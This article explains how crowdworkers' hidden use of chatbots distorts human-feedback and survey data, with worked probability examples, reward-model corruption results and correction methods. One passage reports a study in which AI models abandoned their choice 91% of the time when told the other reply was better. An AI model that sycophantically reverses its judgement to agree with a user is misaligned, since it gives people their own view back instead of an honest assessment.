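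The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million under this rule because its software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 2026). The regulator also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the system. Uber has appealed, and it told the Associated Press that it had abandoned these policies years ago (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*). If the decision stands, a platform that automatically locks out annotators when a detector flags them would run much the same risk.

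### A decision about one worker

Suppose a company pays 500 people to compare chatbot replies and write short critiques. It bans AI for both, and it estimates that 5% of its workers delegate. It has tried its checks on people it watched working alone and on others it told to use a chatbot. (All the numbers here are invented.)

In July, one worker's choices match the company's reference answers unusually often. The company treats this only as a reason to look again, and sets a cutoff for August before the month begins. The worker's August result exceeds the cutoff. In the trials, 60% of chatbot users exceeded it, compared with 2% of people working alone, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. Among 500 workers, the check would flag about 15 who delegate and nine or ten who don't, so the probability that this worker delegates is about 61%.

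The worker's critiques also arrive as long pastes, and a detector labels them AI-written. Long pastes were five times as common among chatbot users as among others. Among people who pasted, chatbot users were twice as likely to get the AI-written label. Tab switches add no evidence beyond the pastes, so the company ignores them. The combined ratio is 30 × 5 × 2, or 300, which raises the probability to 94%.

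This is enough to keep the worker's labels out of training for now, but not enough for dismissal, for which the company requires 99%. A manager with the authority to overrule the checks writes to the worker. The manager identifies the batches and explains that the choices closely follow a chatbot's and that the critiques look pasted and AI-written, but doesn't give the cutoffs. The company keeps the account open and continues to pay the worker.

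The worker replies that they write their critiques in Portuguese and translate them with an AI tool, and sends dated drafts. That explains both the pastes and the detector's result, so the manager drops those two signals and the probability returns to 61%. The drafts don't show whether the worker chose between the replies themselves, since someone could ask a chatbot which reply is better and then write the reasons without help.

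The manager therefore offers the worker a paid session of 60 new comparisons over a video call. Beforehand, the company estimates about a 70% chance that an honest worker with this August record would match the AI as closely again, and a 5% chance that someone who had been relying on a chatbot would. If the worker matched the AI less closely in the session, the probability of delegation would rise to about 83%, which would justify discarding the labels but still not dismissing the worker.

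The match rate does not change, but the probability drops to about 10%. The worker seems simply to prefer the replies that the chatbot selects. The manager closes the case in writing and restores the labels, and the company adds a line to its instructions saying whether workers may use AI to translate.

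## What AI use does to human-feedback data, and how to correct it

Even a careful requester will keep some delegated answers, because every check misses some. Workers who copy from one chatbot all lean toward its choices, so their errors add up over many labels, whereas the errors of tired workers who click at random go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

### How delegation can reverse a majority

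When workers compare replies A and B, the share of labels that favor A is a mixture:

observed share = human rate × honest share + AI rate × delegated share

Suppose 45% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a chatbot picks A 70% of the time, and workers delegate 30% of their labels to the chatbot. The share of labels favoring A is then .70 × .45 + .30 × .70, or 52.5%, even though most people prefer B. A reward model fitted to honest labels would score A about 0.2 points below B. A reward model fitted to the mixed labels scores A 0.1 points above B, and the developer then trains a chatbot to write more replies like A.

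In this example, the majority flips once workers delegate more than 20% of the labels. That threshold is the distance from the human rate to 50%, divided by the distance from the human rate to the AI rate, or 5/25. Clearer preferences are harder to overturn, so if only 30% of people preferred A, workers would have to delegate more than half the labels to flip the majority.

Carelessness affects the data differently from delegation to AI. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an inattentive annotator's label as a coin flip. If 30% of the labels were coin flips, A's share would be 46.5%. Coin flips pull the share toward 50% but can't push it past that point, so the requester can compensate by buying more labels. More labels from workers who delegate would only make the requester more certain of the wrong answer.

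The formula treats delegation as evenly spread across comparisons, but workers probably delegate the ones that take the most effort. If possible, a requester should therefore estimate the shares separately for short and long items.

### Why agreement can rise as the data get worse

Requesters often judge quality by how often two workers agree. Suppose two honest workers agree on 65% of comparisons, an honest worker and a copier on 60%, and two copiers on 90%. If the requester compares two labels on each item, overall agreement depends on how many workers copy:

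| Share of labels delegated | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 100% | 90% |

At 30% AI use, which is enough to reverse the majority in the earlier example, agreement is the same as when everyone was honest. Above 30%, agreement rises, and a manager who rewards agreement would conclude that the work had improved.

The coin-flip model paper recommends checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated, but this check has a similar weakness. It should expose someone who clicks at random. But a chatbot will often repeat its answer, so a worker who copies it can look more consistent than an honest worker who is unsure about a difficult item.

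### Written answers that sound alike

In written feedback, AI use also reduces variety. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers a language model wrote. The AI's answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. (They also ran the survey that Zulkey describes, in which 34% of respondents reported using AI.)

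Zulkey reports that the human answers used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Xu illustrates the danger with a workplace survey on diversity. If employees answer with AI, the employer may see only pleasant answers and conclude that nobody faces discrimination.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of AI use in practice. The AI's answers weren't based on anything the participants had said, whereas respondents who used AI most often said they did so for help expressing their own thoughts. An answer that starts from a person's opinion should reflect that opinion more closely than one an AI writes from scratch.

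Veselovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in work that people had submitted. Summaries that the classifier labeled AI-written scored 45.6% on their measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others. Some of the gap may come from the classifier, which could be more likely to label a typical-looking summary as AI-written. A requester who wanted one good summary might still prefer the more complete AI-written ones, but a developer collecting critiques to learn what different people notice would learn less from such similar responses.

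### What AI judges prefer

The direction of the bias depends on which answers the AI favors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI judges are known to favor longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. The evidence cited for these tendencies dates from 2023, so it doesn't establish how strong the tendencies are in current models.

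A requester can measure these tendencies in its own reference answers. To test for position bias, it can show the AI judge each pair of replies in both orders. A judge without this bias will usually pick the same reply both times. To test for self-preference, the requester can include replies from the judge's own model and check whether the judge chooses them more often than supervised people do.

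Later tests show that style can still mislead reward models, which are AI models trained to score replies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a benchmark that varies the style of the better and worse replies. One large reward model picked the better reply 92% of the time under the easiest conditions but only 54% under the hardest, barely better than guessing. The paper's own best model fell only from 98% to 94%, so this weakness is avoidable.

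A chatbot may also just agree with the worker. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had AI models choose between two replies, then told them the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91% of the time. A worker who tells a chatbot which reply they prefer may therefore get their own opinion back. This would harm the data less than copying the chatbot's independent choice, but the worker would not get a real second opinion.

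### How much corruption a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons, then trained reward models of two sizes on each version and tested them all on the same unaltered comparisons.

The main measure was the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies. Halving the gap took 16.3% wrong labels for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the preferred reply higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong.

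The two measures differ because random swaps shrink a preference without reversing it. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers A's share to 77% and the gap to 1.2. Most labels still favor A, so accuracy doesn't change.

A weaker signal can still matter when a developer uses the scores to choose replies. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, had the corrupted models pick the best, and scored their picks with a model trained on the unaltered data. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% swapped, they were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more replies, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

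It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This result comes from a single dataset and is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear case would seem likely to mislead the model more. If it holds up, delegating to AI could be especially harmful on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which may also be the ones workers are most tempted to hand over to AI.

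None of this corruption came from AI delegation, and the percentages can't be applied directly to delegated labels. Swapping a label always reverses it, whereas a delegated label often matches what the worker would have chosen. If the AI disagrees with the worker on 40% of comparisons, delegating 30% of labels changes only 12% of all labels. Workers would have to delegate about 41% to change 16.3%.

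By this count, delegation looks less harmful than random swaps, but its errors share a direction, so they can reverse preferences rather than just weaken them. An accuracy test can also miss these errors. If the test labels come from the same workers, a reward model that has learned the chatbot's preferences will score well for predicting them.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on reward models trained with labels that workers actually delegated to AI. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the conditioned agreement score, simulated workers who copy from AI but tested only whether they could detect the copying. In a direct experiment, people would label the same comparisons alone and with a chatbot. Researchers would then train reward models on different mixtures of the two sets of labels and test the models on the choices of new, supervised people.

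### When AI labels are as good as human ones

Unaided human labels are an imperfect standard. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 Prolific workers compared AI replies and then explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, the worker's explanation didn't mention anything wrong. Some workers may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, but many defended the reply they had rejected. A sensible written reason is therefore weak evidence that a worker made the choice it supports.

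*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with 6% in UltraFeedback, a dataset an AI labeled. But labels can be consistent and still wrong. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback had put the wrong reply first in nearly half the examples, and that people found it only by inspecting the data months after its release. (The 6% may refer to a corrected version.)

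Nakamura and colleagues found that an AI's labels can also be better than those of casual workers. If workers secretly use a good model on a task with correct answers, the requester might therefore get more accurate labels.

People who use AI openly produce the best results. At the AI company Skywork, Liu and colleagues had annotators check preference data under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

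| What the annotators could use | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two replies | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes on what a good reply needed | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

In a separate comparison, filtering the data with AI models alone added 0.1 points. This gain and the one from unaided people are too small to mean much, because the datasets for the three conditions already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is well above that. But several of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding or factual accuracy, where looking things up helps, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

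In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI label every comparison first. They trained a reward model on those labels and used its scores to find the comparisons the AI had probably mislabeled, which people then corrected. On two datasets, this matched full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work.

A worker's secret use of a chatbot differs from the planned use of AI in Skywork and *RLTHF*. The Skywork annotators had to make the final judgment themselves, and the rules forbade them to rely fully on AI. When AI models labeled data for the project, the researchers knew which labels came from the models, combined several models and randomized the order of the replies. *RLTHF* gives the hard cases to people and the easy ones to the AI, whereas workers who delegate to save effort are likely to give the AI the hard cases and keep the easy ones.

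Hidden use also leaves the developer unable to correct the AI's mistakes, because it can't tell the AI's labels from a person's.

### How a little AI use changes a survey result

Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of AI assistance in surveys and experiments. In one, 10% assistance reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In the other, by Westwood and Frederick, 4.4% assistance raised an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. The second result seems more alarming, even though it involves less than half as much AI use. The mixture formula shows what each result implies.

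The first result, 0.36, is 90% of 0.40, as we would expect if the treatment had no effect on the AI's answers. Detecting an effect that small takes about 23% more participants. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which reports the simulation, puts the increase at up to 30%. Some of the difference may be because AI users' answers were less consistent across related questions, which adds variation.

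For 4.4% of answers to move a result by 2.3 points, those answers must differ from the rest by about 52 points (2.3/0.044). This would happen if, for example, 40% of people agreed with a statement and an AI agreed 92% of the time. AI models can be that one-sided, but on many questions they won't be.

At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed on Prolific, the first effect would fall only to about 0.396 and the second estimate would rise by about half a point. Errors this small wouldn't matter much in most studies, but they could in a close election poll or a study of a rare opinion. If only 1% of people hold an opinion, a few false answers could double the count.

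Zhang and colleagues measured a shift in real data when they asked participants on seven online platforms how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers excluded those who failed, MTurk's average dropped to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant.

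Some of the excluded answers may have been true, though. Real people who use AI on surveys probably consider doing so more acceptable than others do, so part of the shift toward the in-person group's average comes from leaving out people who hold the less popular view.

### Dropping, weighting and marking suspect labels

Dropping flagged labels works if the check is sensitive enough. In the first example, 300 of every 1,000 labels are delegated and A's share is 52.5%. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would leave 60 delegated labels and 693 honest ones. A's share would fall to 47%, which restores the correct majority. With a sensitivity of 20%, A would still lead with 51.4%.

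Many checks are weaker and flag more honest work. With these checks, giving suspect labels less weight wastes less honest work than discarding them, but it also removes less bias. Suppose a check flags 60% of delegated labels and 20% of honest ones. Dropping every flagged label would lower A's share to 49.4%. Weighting each label by the probability that it is honest would lower it only to 51.3%, because some of the chatbot's influence remains in both the flagged and unflagged labels.

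A third option builds the AI into the reward model's training. If q is the probability that a worker delegated a particular label, then:

P(label favors A) = (1 − q) × P(a person prefers A) + q × P(the AI prefers A)

The developer gets the last term from its reference answers and adjusts the reward model's scores to fit only the human part. The coin-flip model has the same structure but uses ½ in place of the AI's rate. In the example, the correction would recover the true 45% if q and the AI's rate are right. If q is too low, some of the chatbot's preferences stay in the scores, and if it is too high, the correction pushes the scores too far the other way.

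Whatever the requester chooses, it should keep the original labels and record why each suspect label was flagged, since a later check may clear some of the workers. It can then train one reward model with the suspect labels and one without, and see where they disagree. The requester should apply the strictest standard to the labels used for testing, because if those are contaminated, every other repair can look successful.

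Existing automated methods for cleaning preference data can make this problem worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes several, including one that removes or reverses a label if an AI judge scores the rejected reply higher, and another in which six reward models vote on each label. If the judge resembles the chatbot the workers used, it will agree with delegated labels more often than with honest ones. Suppose it agrees with 90% of the delegated labels and 60% of the honest ones. Removing every label it disagrees with would raise the delegated share from 30% to 39%.

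Such cleaning can still help when one reply is objectively better. Liu and colleagues at Skywork got consistent gains by reversing labels that people or AI models had judged to be wrong. The method is much riskier for labels that record opinions.

### Who disappears with the flagged workers

Removing workers changes whose preferences the dataset represents. According to Zulkey, participants who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI for writing. Veselovsky and colleagues found modestly higher AI use among younger workers. The estimated probability of AI use fell by 0.18 percentage points per year of age, or about 5 points between a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old.

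Suppose a group makes up 20% of workers, and 70% of its members prefer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. The overall rate is 46%. If 30% of the group and 10% of the others delegate their work to AI, removing everyone who delegates leaves a sample in which the group's share is 16% and A's rate is 44.9%. The requester can correct this by giving the group's remaining members more weight, but only if it knows who belongs to the group and if the remaining members have the same preferences as those removed. A false positive rate that differs between groups would add to the distortion.

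A filter meant to improve the quality of human-feedback data can change the values a reward model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether annotators really hold the preferences they report, removed the most inconsistent annotators from such data. The majority view of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed annotators were not known to use AI, so these figures don't predict what removing AI users would do.

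Removing all of a worker's data also throws away mostly honest work if the worker delegates only occasionally, as even the heaviest ChatGPT users in the Prolific data did. A requester that can identify the suspect batches should remove only those.

### Collecting a supervised sample

The most reliable way to correct the data is to have people relabel some of the items under supervision. The requester should choose these items at random from the whole dataset, because a sample of only suspicious items can't show how much AI use has shifted the labels overall. It should also recruit people similar to those it originally wanted, not just those who are easiest to supervise.

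To tell a 45% preference from an even split, it would need about 780 independent labels for an 80% chance of success. It could also use a smaller sample to correct a large number of AI labels. Xia and colleagues developed a method for doing this when the developer knows which labels came from an AI. In its simplest form:

1. Have the AI label a large set of comparisons. Suppose it prefers A in 70% of 10,000.
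2. Have supervised people label a smaller set of 500, and run the AI on those too.
3. Measure the difference. Suppose people prefer A in 45% of the 500 and the AI does in 70%, a gap of 25 points.
4. Subtract the gap from the result for the large set, which gives 45%.

The full method makes this subtraction inside the training formula and adjusts for differences between the replies in the two sets. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI ones doesn't generally remove the bias.

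With these numbers, the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the 500 human labels alone only if the AI and people disagree on fewer than about 30% of comparisons.

The labels in the human sample also have to come from humans. If workers secretly delegated 30% of those 500 labels to the same AI, they would appear to prefer A 52.5% of the time. The measured gap would shrink to 17.5 points, and the corrected estimate would be 52.5%, as wrong as the original. Supervision therefore matters more for this small set than for any other part of the data.

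### Reporting a range

A requester that can't collect new labels can still report how far the answer might be from the one it observed. To recover the human rate, it rearranges the mixture formula:

human rate = (observed share − AI rate × delegated share) / honest share

An observed share of 52.5%, a delegated share of 30% and an AI rate of 70% again give 45%. But the requester rarely knows the delegated share and the AI rate exactly. If it knows that workers delegated 30% of the labels but not what the AI chose, the human rate, meaning the rate among labels workers chose themselves, could be anywhere from 32% to 75%. Reference answers narrow this range considerably. If the AI rate is between 60% and 80% and the delegated share is between 20% and 40%, the human rate is between 34% and 51%.

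Most of that range favors B, but a bare majority for A is still possible. The range also describes only the workers who answered for themselves. If the workers who used AI have different tastes, no calculation from these labels can recover what they would have chosen.
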